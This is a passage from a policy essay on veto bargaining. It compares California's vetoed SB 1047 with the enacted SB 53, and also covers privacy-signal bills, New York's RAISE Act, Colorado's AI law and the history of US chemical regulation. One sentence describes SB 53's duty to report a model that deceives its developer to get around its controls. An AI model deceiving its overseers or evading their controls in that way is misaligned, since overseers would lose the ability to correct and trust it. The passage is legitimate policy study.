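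These results are strong evidence that Congress often passes bills it knows the president will reject, but weaker evidence of why it does so. Congress can know that the president will veto one bill without knowing which other bill he would sign. For example, reporters expected President Clinton to veto a 1995 spending bill for the Justice Department and other agencies, but *Congressional Quarterly* thought the veto might open a new round of negotiations. Gilmour himself concludes that Republicans did not want many of that Congress's spending vetoes and may have overestimated their power to force changes on Clinton. Cameron, using stricter criteria, counted only five clear blame-game vetoes between 1945 and 1992.

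The House voted 54 times in four years to repeal all or part of the Affordable Care Act while Democrats held the Senate or the White House, according to a *Washington Post* count cited in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and Gibson, 2020). The wish to blame opponents doesn't explain this repetition either, because one failure would have shown voters who was blocking repeal. Cameron and Gibson suggest that members were trying to impress their own party's donors, activists and primary voters, who cannot easily tell a committed legislator from one who merely wants to stay in office. Passing hopeless bills takes time that a less committed member would not give, so the effort is a credible sign of commitment.

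Cameron and Gibson sketch this theory without a formal proof. One implication, which they describe as speculative, is that time spent on message bills may leave a party less time for the slow drafting that gives it a good bill to pass when it finally has the votes.

### Signs that separate bargaining from blame

The most useful evidence of whether a veto was planned to assign blame is what informed observers expected when the bill passed. If the veto surprised them, it cannot have been planned for that purpose. If they expected it, the next bill helps show whether the legislature is bargaining. A legislature that is bargaining should move toward the executive's position, preferably on the points in the veto message. Sending the same text back to the same executive suggests a message bill, unless something else has changed.

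Comparing a vetoed bill with its weaker successor can't show that the sponsors learned from the veto, because they may have planned both bills from the start. Gilmour describes a strategy in which Congress first passes an uncompromising bill to draw a veto and later passes a reduced version that the president will sign, which gives a party both a campaign issue and a law.

Votes and timing also help identify blame-game vetoes. Cameron considers one likely when a prominent bill passes just before a presidential election, under divided government, by a narrow party-line majority that could not override. Either no override attempt follows, or one fails badly. Cameron and Gibson found that override attempts have often been hopeless. Of 40 that failed in the House between 1975 and 2018, 24 fell short by more than 10 percent of the votes required.

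### Governors of the legislature's own party

Several of these signs are of little use in one-party states such as California and Colorado. Legislators who damage a governor of their own party risk damaging themselves, so the usual motive for provoking a blame-game veto is weak. Vote margins are a poor guide in California because legislators there do not override vetoes even when they have the votes. The models also predict that vetoes become more likely as the legislature and the executive grow further apart, yet these two states had the highest veto rates in the country in MultiState's count.

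The ranking does not show that party is irrelevant, because a simple ranking cannot separate party from other influences on vetoes. In *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?* (2008), Klarner and Karch studied 48 states from 1971 to 2002 and found that the partisan alignment of the legislature, the governor's formal powers and the electoral cycle all affected veto activity.

More fundamentally, a single line represents many disputes within a party poorly. If a governor shares a sponsor's aims but objects to the cost or to one technical requirement, removing a single provision may do more to win a signature than weakening the whole bill. If legislators leave the governor to stop bills they would rather not vote against, as Kousser suggested, their behavior is closer to Cameron and Gibson's account than to a contest between parties.

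### California's opt-out signal bills

California's two bills on privacy signals are a good test of whether sponsors learn from a veto, because the veto message was specific. The state's privacy law lets consumers tell a business not to sell or share their personal information, but doing this one website at a time is tedious. An opt-out preference signal is a setting that sends the request automatically to every site a person visits. Businesses in California already had to honor the signal, but according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, Chrome, Edge and Safari had declined to build it in. Together they made up more than 90 percent of the desktop browser market.

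Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's AB 3048 would have required the setting in both browsers and mobile operating systems. In his *AB 3048 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected only to the mobile requirement. He noted that no major mobile operating system had such an option, while most browsers either had one or let users add it with a plug-in. He argued that developers should address design questions before regulators did, so that mobile devices would remain easy to use.

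Supporters thought this reasoning was backwards. Consumer Reports, in *California Business Groups (Still) Want It To Be Hard To Use Your Privacy Rights*, replied that the bill was meant to require controls that developers had failed to provide voluntarily. If the absence of a feature is a reason not to mandate it, companies can avoid a mandate by not building the feature. Newsom's position is easier to defend if he meant that a mandate was premature, and he did write that he was concerned about imposing one "at this time".

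Lowenthal began the second attempt without a concession. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 566* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, describes the new bill as "virtually identical" to AB 3048. In response to the veto message, the privacy agency, which sponsored the bill, promised to work with developers on the specifications before the mobile requirement took effect. It also warned that leaving out mobile systems would leave out apps, the main way many people, including children, use the internet. Consumer Reports pointed out that in 2011 all the major browsers had added an earlier "Do Not Track" setting within months.

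The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the bill for reasons that went beyond phones. They argued that voters had made the signals optional when they approved a privacy measure in 2020, that states defined such signals differently, and that nobody had settled what should happen when a signal conflicted with a user's other privacy settings.

The bill then shrank in stages:

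| Date in 2025 | Change to AB 566 |
|---|---|
| April | Lowenthal agrees to remove the privacy agency's power to update the definitions of "browser" and "mobile operating system" |
| By early June | Mobile operating systems removed before the Assembly vote |
| July | Lowenthal tells a Senate committee that he will also remove browser engines, the underlying software that browsers use to display pages |
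| September | Browser engines removed, along with a duty to disclose which types of data the signal covers; browser makers protected from liability when another business ignores a signal |

Privacy Daily's *Browser Engines Carved Out From California Opt-Out Preference Bill* (2025) reports the changes from June and July, and the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) lists the final ones. The Assembly approved the final version 57 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA AB566*, and Newsom signed it on October 8, 2025. Browser makers have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

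This sequence fits the learning account well. Newsom named one provision, the sponsor removed it, and he signed the result. Nothing suggests that Democratic legislators wanted to embarrass him. His veto message implies that he would have signed a browser-only bill in 2024. If so, the attempt to include phones delayed the law by a year. Trying for the mobile requirement again in early 2025 was still reasonable, because Lowenthal could avoid the risk of another veto by removing it before the bill reached the governor.

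Lowenthal also gave ground on browser engines, the disclosure duty and liability, which Newsom had not mentioned in his veto message. Opponents and colleagues probably won some of these concessions during the second trip through the legislature. A sponsor who plans concessions from the veto message alone may underestimate how much they will have to give up.

The surviving provisions still impose a real mandate. But the law defines a browser as an application for finding and navigating websites and does not cover mobile operating systems, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. It therefore does not affect most tracking inside phone apps, which is the gap the privacy agency had warned about.

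### New York: changing a bill as a condition of signing

A governor can sometimes get concessions without a veto. In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that legislative leaders agree to change it afterwards, through what is called a chapter amendment. Many bills reach the governor months after the legislature has passed them, which leaves time to negotiate while a veto is still possible.

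Governor Kathy Hochul used this method on the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI developers that the legislature passed in June 2025. She signed it that December after the sponsors accepted extensive changes, which the legislature enacted in 2026. The agreed text took much of its structure and wording from California's SB 53.

| Term | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
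| Safety plans | Write a safety protocol and publish it with redactions | Write and publish a safety framework |
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such prohibition |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
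| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The sponsors gave up the bill's most forceful provision, the prohibition on release, and accepted a 90 percent cut in the maximum penalties. They kept the short reporting deadline and gained a specialized office. Whether the exchange weakened the law overall depends partly on how much the office does, and nobody can judge that before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

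In the model, chapter amendments shift power toward the governor. In ordinary veto bargaining only the legislature writes offers, so a governor whose ideal is 3 has to accept a bill at 6 or get nothing. If the governor can make the final offer, the legislature has to accept a bill at 3 or get nothing. New York's practice falls in between, since leaders can refuse the governor's terms and risk a veto. The governor also signs first and risks being left with the original text if the legislature fails to pass the amendment, but the method works because both sides expect to deal with each other again.

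### Colorado: changing a law before it takes effect

Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 without first getting it amended. The law covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how the systems treated protected groups. Companies that used them also generally had to assess the systems' effects, notify the people affected and offer them a way to appeal.

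Polis wrote to legislators that he feared a patchwork of state rules would hold back innovation. He also objected that the law regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. He asked the legislature to revise the law before its duties began on February 1, 2026.

Because the governor signed Colorado's 2024 bill, its text would take effect if negotiations over a revision failed, whereas a veto would have left the state with no law. The bill's supporters could therefore refuse a revision they disliked. A bill to revise the law failed in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, legislators again could not agree on new terms, and they postponed the law's duties to June 30, 2026.

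In May 2026, before the new date arrived, the legislature repealed the 2024 rules and replaced them with a narrower law, SB 26-189, so the main requirements that Polis signed in 2024 never took effect. The new law drops the general duty of care and the required impact assessments. Starting January 1, 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision, explain unfavorable outcomes and provide for human review.

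Supporters got a law on the subject, which a veto in 2024 might have denied them. But the delay between signing and enforcement gave opponents two more years to bargain before any company had to comply. A sponsor who accepts a distant effective date to win a signature may therefore have to defend the bill again.

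## Cutting a bill back: California's frontier AI bill and its successor

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed its successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Senator Scott Wiener authored both bills. In SB 53, he dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the audits, but kept most of the disclosure requirements.

### What SB 1047 would have required

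The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed both houses, covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did the same.

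Before training a model, a developer had to put protections in place against theft and misuse, be able to shut the model down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything other than training, evaluation and legal compliance. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

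The bill would also have required companies that rent out computing power to identify customers buying enough of it to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance.

### A veto message with no single fix

In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's whole approach, whereas the veto of the opt-out signal bill had named one provision to remove. He wrote that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology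 and were based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers needed safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did not act.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener objected that Newsom's veto message was contradictory because it faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend the bill. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi criticized the preference for regulating uses. He argued that if a developer has built a system unsafely, the state cannot enforce limits on what users do with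 it or on what the system itself does.

Both sides of the debate over regulating models by size had a point. A small model trained for biology could be more dangerous than a large one that answers customers' questions, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. But a rule based on how a model is used comes too late if someone steals the model or it causes harm inside the company that built it.

Politics also mattered. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, the bill had alarmed prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who were nervous about antagonizing the technology industry. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributes the veto to industry pressure. If so, no redesign of the thresholds alone would have prevented the veto.

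### The working group

Newsom asked three experts to study how the state should govern advanced AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments, and issued its final report on June 17.

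Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, endorsed no bill. They drew on the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet to argue that governments should sometimes act on forecasts and tests before harm occurs, and that outsiders should be able to check what an industry says about its own products. They summarized this as "trust but verify", and made recommendations in four areas:

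- Developers should disclose more about their safety practices, security and testing before release. An index of major developers had given them an average score of only 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks.
- Independent researchers should be able to test models without companies banning or suing them.
- Whistleblower protection should extend to dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own policy but no existing law.
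- Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to. The definition of an incident should start narrow so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones.

The group also supplied some of the evidence that Newsom had said was missing. Since the veto, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the evidence of weapons risks and of loss of control had grown even between their draft and final versions.

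Transformer described the recommendations as mostly mirroring the policies Newsom had vetoed, which is true of those on disclosure, outside checks, incident reports and whistleblowers. But the group did not recommend a ban on release or a shutdown requirement and, as Transformer noted, it said little about legal liability.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

Wiener began with a small bill and added to it, whereas Lowenthal had brought back his opt-out bill almost unchanged and then cut it. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the early version of SB 53 mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies, and some safety advocates were disappointed that it didn't require reporting or auditing.

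| Date in 2025 | Stage of SB 53 |
|---|---|
| May 28 | Senate passes the early version, 37–0 |
| July | Wiener adds published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports; an Assembly committee adds annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 |
| September 5 | Audits removed; revenue threshold for large developers raised from $100 million to $500 million; Attorney General loses the power to redefine which developers the law covers |
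| September 12–13 | Assembly passes the final version, 59–7, and the Senate agrees, 29–8 |
| September 29 | Newsom signs |

The July additions came three weeks after the working group's report, and the bill's supporters presented them as the report's recommendations in legislative form. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored both bills, said the amendments would "codify" the report. A letter led by the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, matched provisions of SB 53 to passages of the report. This was an effective approach because the governor had commissioned the report, so a second veto would have meant rejecting his own experts' advice.

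The sequence also meant that the Senate's committees had studied a much smaller bill than the one that came back from the Assembly. Eight senators voted against the final version. At least five of them had supported the earlier bill, since only three senators had missed the unanimous vote in May.

The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. In July, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the audits would carry out the working group's advice on third-party assessment, and that starting them in 2030 would give a young auditing industry time to grow. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told Bloomberg Law (*California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025) that companies would have to write their own safety protocols, publish them and follow them. The audits would have checked whether companies followed their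 protocols. In September, the committee listed the removal of the audits among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

The committee reheard the bill on September 11 because the floor amendments were substantial. Each side could call two witnesses, who had two minutes each, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

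One late change broadened the bill. The July version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, according to MultiState. The final law sets the threshold at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage.

### The two texts compared

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a "large frontier developer" as a developer whose annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, is above $500 million.

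| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to large developers | Mostly narrowed |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish a protocol before training | Large developers write, follow and publish a framework | Weakened |
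| Release | Test the model; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a transparency report; large developers summarize their risk assessments | Ban dropped |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down models promptly | No requirement | Dropped |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Dropped |
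| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mostly weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents | Narrowed, with stronger remedies |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
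| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; Attorney General can seek damages | No new liability for harm | Dropped |
| Computing providers | Must check large customers | No requirement | Dropped |
| State board | Board of Frontier Models | None | Dropped |
| Public computing cluster | Plan for "CalCompute", if funded | Same, with a later deadline | Kept |
| City and county rules | Not displaced | New local rules on catastrophic AI risk displaced | Added |

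SB 53 changed which incidents must be reported, as well as the deadlines. Under SB 1047, the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, was reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury, when a warning is less useful for preventing the harm. However, SB 53 adds a category that does not depend on injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents, as the working group had advised.

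SB 1047 would have forbidden the most dangerous uses of models inside the company. SB 53 instead only requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries give officials regular information about models that the public may never see.

The whistleblower provisions cover fewer people but give them more help in court. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. Employees not covered by these provisions keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

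SB 53's maximum penalties are much smaller than SB 1047's. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. But SB 1047 would have reserved its large penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 also penalizes a missing report or a company's failure to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties.

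CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups, survived because few people objected to it. Both bills called for a consortium to plan the cluster, and even the planning depended on a later appropriation. The responsible state agency estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million.

### Whether the changes answered the veto

SB 53 met the demand for evidence best. Its findings cite the working group, and Newsom (2025) wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that the bill built on the group's report. He also welcomed a provision that lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting.

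SB 53 did not resolve the objection to regulating by size. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a second measure of size, the developer's revenue. A small company with a dangerous specialized model is therefore at least as likely to escape the main duties as it was under SB 1047. The legislature conceded in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The bill also does not take into account whether anyone uses a model in hiring, medicine or other sensitive settings.

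Bommasani and colleagues only partly support this design. They advise against using computing power alone and suggest it might work best as an easily applied first filter. They also warn that general measures of company size could miss influential small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, but accept that a revenue threshold could be appropriate if lawmakers want to protect startups. SB 53 combines the two measures, which excludes large companies that do not train frontier models but does nothing about dangerous small developers.

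SB 53 moved away from the adaptability Newsom had asked for. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold by regulation every year. SB 53 has the Department of Technology recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes another bill. SB 53's lower penalties also fit poorly with Newsom's call for severe consequences.

In his veto message, Newsom had not criticized the shutdown capability, the audits or the ban on release. Removing them still made the size threshold less of a problem, because a badly drawn threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light. That may explain why Newsom signed a bill with a threshold he had criticized, although he did not mention the threshold in his signing message.

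### Who changed position

Li's change of position was the most useful to Wiener. She had opposed SB 1047, but she joined Chayes and Cuéllar in a statement supporting SB 53, published in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). They said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report, but did not claim that it carries them all out.

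In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and said it preferred disclosure to detailed technical mandates. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that SB 53 could be worth passing even though it would not relieve most people's worries about AI.

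OpenAI remained wary, and in August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law does not accept the European code, and it allows a federal standard to replace only the incident-reporting rules, provided that standard is at least as strict.

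Most organized opponents changed their arguments but stayed opposed. In 2024 they had warned that liability would crush startups. Transformer reported that in 2025 they complained, mostly in private, about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and six other business groups against the bill in September. It also printed a letter in which the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was not in the final text. The group's other objections still applied, including that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that published reports could reveal business strategy or help attackers. According to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, large companies spent millions on a last attempt to stop the bill.

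These groups' continued opposition suggests that Wiener's concessions did not win industry's agreement. The concessions may still have made it easier for the governor to disagree with industry.

### A workable law or an empty one

Supporters of the narrower law, SB 53, can point out that it legally binds large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Leading developers had already published safety policies voluntarily, but they could ignore them without legal consequences. Each framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it manages risks from internal use. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, adds that California requires companies to publish their safety plans, while the European Union has companies send theirs privately to regulators.

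Dropping the ban on release also made practical sense. The ban depended on judging when a risk was "unreasonable", and Bommasani and colleagues described the methods for testing AI models as immature. A developer could have passed weak tests and released a dangerous model, or held back a safe one for fear of a lawsuit. New York's legislature gave up a similar ban in the negotiations over the RAISE Act.

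Critics reply that the companies now set the standard by which the state judges them. A developer can write a cautious but undemanding framework, follow it and comply fully. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Transformer called the result more "trust" than "verify", since without audits, discovering a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Even the supporters' letter in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' bill analysis described the requirements as minimal compared with what companies were already doing. This was meant to reassure legislators about the cost, but it also implies that the law would change little at the most careful companies.

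Enforcement is another weak point. The Department of Justice estimated that an earlier version would require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without more funding.

The critics are right that SB 53 is a different kind of law. SB 1047 would have limited what a developer could do with a dangerous model, while SB 53 mainly governs what the developer must disclose about it. But the realistic alternative in 2025 was probably no law, because the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 was still in office. Disclosure also has some value. Although SB 53 creates no new liability, the frameworks developers publish could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care in a lawsuit over a harm.

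The audit requirement is the hardest cut to defend. Newsom had not objected to it, his own experts had called for independent checks, and the 2030 start already allowed for the shortage of auditors. However, the experts had mainly wanted independent researchers to test the models, while the audits would have checked whether companies followed their own plans. Still, the audits would have given the state regular evidence that did not depend on a whistleblower. No one can know whether Newsom would have signed the bill with the audits in it.

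Starting January 1, 2027, the state must publish annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. Until then, there is little official evidence on whether the law has changed developers' conduct.

### The return of the audits

Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law requires frontier companies to have an independent audit every year, a check that was in SB 1047 and that California had twice failed to enact. Bommasani and colleagues had noted in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering such audits. Because developers generally offer the same models across the country, an audit done for Illinois may also reveal problems that matter to Californians.

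California returned to auditing that autumn by enacting AB 1405 and SB 813. Both bills were introduced in 2025, and neither originally required frontier developers to undergo audits. AB 1405 was by Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audits to SB 53. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed that the state approve private organizations to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries.

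These original designs addressed the lack of an established auditing industry, which was the Assembly committee's reason for delaying audits until 2030. A state that has rules for auditors can more easily require audits later. However, a weakness of the voluntary approach in SB 813's first version is that developers have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide.

New York's RAISE Act has the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports as SB 1047. A company operating in both states must therefore meet that deadline for incidents New York's law covers, even though California's law allows 15 days. Federal preemption could remove these state requirements, including the ones Wiener kept.

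## Trading with industry: two rounds of American chemical law

Supporters of regulation can also offer industry preemption in exchange for stronger federal powers. In 2016, after a decade of failed bills, Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) more power over industrial chemicals and manufacturers partial protection from state rules. The original act had passed only on the third attempt. Industry accepted a compromise in 1976 because it feared a stricter bill the following year, and in 2016 because it had learned that a weak federal law left it exposed to state regulation.

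### Notice or approval

President Nixon proposed the first bill in February 1971. It would have let EPA restrict hazardous chemicals and set tests for them. Dow Chemical later argued that 27 existing laws made a new one unnecessary. John Quarles, a senior EPA official, answered this kind of argument in testimony reported in EPA's *Quarles Testifies on the Need for Toxic Substances Act*. He said the air and water laws dealt with a substance only once it had become pollution, while about 600 new compounds entered the market each year.

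Congress added screening of new chemicals before sale to Nixon's bill, and *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a legislative history published in 1977, identifies this as the main obstacle to agreement for the next five years. Under an approval system, a company cannot sell a chemical until the agency agrees, while under a notice system it informs the agency and may go ahead unless the agency stops it in time. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff or information, because its inaction blocks the chemical under an approval system but lets it through under a notice system.

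In 1972 a Senate committee rejected an amendment requiring EPA to certify that every new chemical had met its testing requirements. The Senate instead passed a bill requiring manufacturers to submit test results for most new chemicals at least 90 days before production. The House wanted this only for chemicals that EPA had listed in advance as likely to be dangerous. It passed its version in the last week of the session, too late for a conference committee.

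Both chambers passed new versions in July 1973, which left more than a year to negotiate. Senate conferees insisted on broad screening and on letting EPA use the new law even where an older one might apply. House conferees, under heavy pressure from industry lobbyists, refused. The first bill had seemed to fail for lack of time, but the second failed over the same disagreement even though there was plenty of time.

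Cost was industry's main objection. The Manufacturing Chemists Association estimated that the legislation would cost between about $360 million and $1.3 billion a year, while EPA estimated roughly $80 million to $140 million. The General Accounting Office, which audits programs for Congress, estimated $100 million to $200 million, closer to EPA's figure. All these estimates depended on how many chemicals EPA would order companies to test, which nobody could know in advance. In October 1975, the sponsors of a new Senate bill postponed it because of continuing worries about cost.

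Meanwhile, several contamination cases had drawn attention to the problem. In 1974 B.F. Goodrich disclosed a cluster of rare liver cancers among workers exposed to vinyl chloride, an ingredient of plastic. In 1975 the pesticide Kepone poisoned workers at a plant in Hopewell, Virginia, and the state closed the James River to fishing. New York closed much of the Hudson to fishing in 1976 because of PCBs, a group of chemicals used in electrical equipment. The bill would not have covered Kepone, because it was a pesticide. The PCB case had the clearest effect on the legislation. A House committee voted down special controls on PCBs by 19 to 16 in June 1976, but the full House added them in August.

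### The terms that ended the deadlock

Representative Bob Eckhardt, a Texas Democrat, proposed a compromise in the screening dispute in October 1975. His bill required notice for all new chemicals, as the Senate wanted, but exempted mixtures of chemicals, which greatly reduced the number of products covered. The Senate passed a similar text 60 to 13 in March 1976. To get his bill through committee, Eckhardt then accepted a weaker substitute that industry supported, and the House passed the substitute 319 to 45.

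The hardest remaining question was how EPA could keep a new chemical off the market after the 90-day notice period. The Senate bill let EPA issue an order effective immediately, while the House bill required it to get an injunction from a federal judge. *In Anticipation* (1976), which compared the two bills that summer, argued that the House procedure might be unworkable because EPA would have to persuade a judge of the risks of a chemical that nobody had studied. The conferees' compromise let EPA issue an order, but if the manufacturer filed a proper objection, the order did not take effect and EPA had to go to court.

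They also removed an amendment that would have let either chamber of Congress cancel EPA's rules. President Ford had just vetoed a pesticide bill over a similar provision. The amendment's sponsor, Representative Henson Moore, voted against the chemicals bill even after his amendment passed. According to the 1977 history, he may have meant to provoke a veto.

*In Anticipation* had predicted that manufacturers might settle if Jimmy Carter, who had a strong environmental record, looked likely to win the presidency in November, because the alternative to the bill would then be a stricter one in 1977 rather than no law at all. The 1977 history gives the same explanation in hindsight, and adds that Ford was reluctant, less than a month before the election, to veto a bill that labor unions supported. Neither account quotes a company saying that Carter's prospects influenced it, but the explanation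 is more credible because it was predicted in advance.

Ford had grounds for a veto. A document in his White House file on the bill, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, pointed out that laws passed since 1971 had closed most of the gaps Nixon's proposal was meant to address, though not the one for PCBs. Ford still signed the bill on October 11, 1976.

### What the first compromise cost

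The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, emphasized in a report that the 1976 law let more than 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without proof that they were safe. Makers of new chemicals had to notify EPA and hand over any data they had, but did not have to run tests first. EPA could order tests only by issuing a formal rule, usually after finding that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which was hard to show without tests.

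About 80 percent of new chemicals went on sale between 1976 and 2016 without a formal safety review, according to testimony by Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law and later ran EPA's chemicals office (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). She said EPA was reasonably confident that some of these chemicals were safe, but for others the 90 days for review ran out.

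EPA's power over existing chemicals proved even weaker. To restrict one, the agency had to find that it posed an unreasonable risk, which meant weighing the harm against the economic cost. It then had to control that risk using the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection. Courts would uphold a restriction only if substantial evidence supported it, a more demanding test than agencies usually face. *In Anticipation* had warned in 1976 that judges would struggle with rules based on probable future harm.

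Asbestos causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, so it should have been one of the easier substances to regulate. EPA spent ten years preparing a rule, issued in 1989, that would have banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. Manufacturers sued, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The court objected that EPA had mainly compared a total ban with doing nothing. Under its reading of "least burdensome", EPA had to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and work upward, showing at each step that the option would leave an unreasonable risk. EPA therefore needed to estimate costs and benefits for every intermediate option as well as for the ban. The court also thought some of the benefits were too small for the price. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three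 lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. The court also found that EPA had not properly examined whether substitutes might be dangerous, for example if brakes without asbestos worked less well.

These objections to parts of the rule were serious, particularly the one about substitutes. But the court's method required so much analysis that EPA could hardly apply it to thousands of chemicals with less evidence against them. According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, the surviving part of the 1989 rule covers only new uses of asbestos. Rothschild (2024), a legal scholar, writes that people long regarded the 1976 law as a "dead letter" after this defeat, and that EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under it. In almost forty years, EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under the law, and Congress had ordered the restrictions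 on one of them, PCBs.

### Why manufacturers came to want a stronger law

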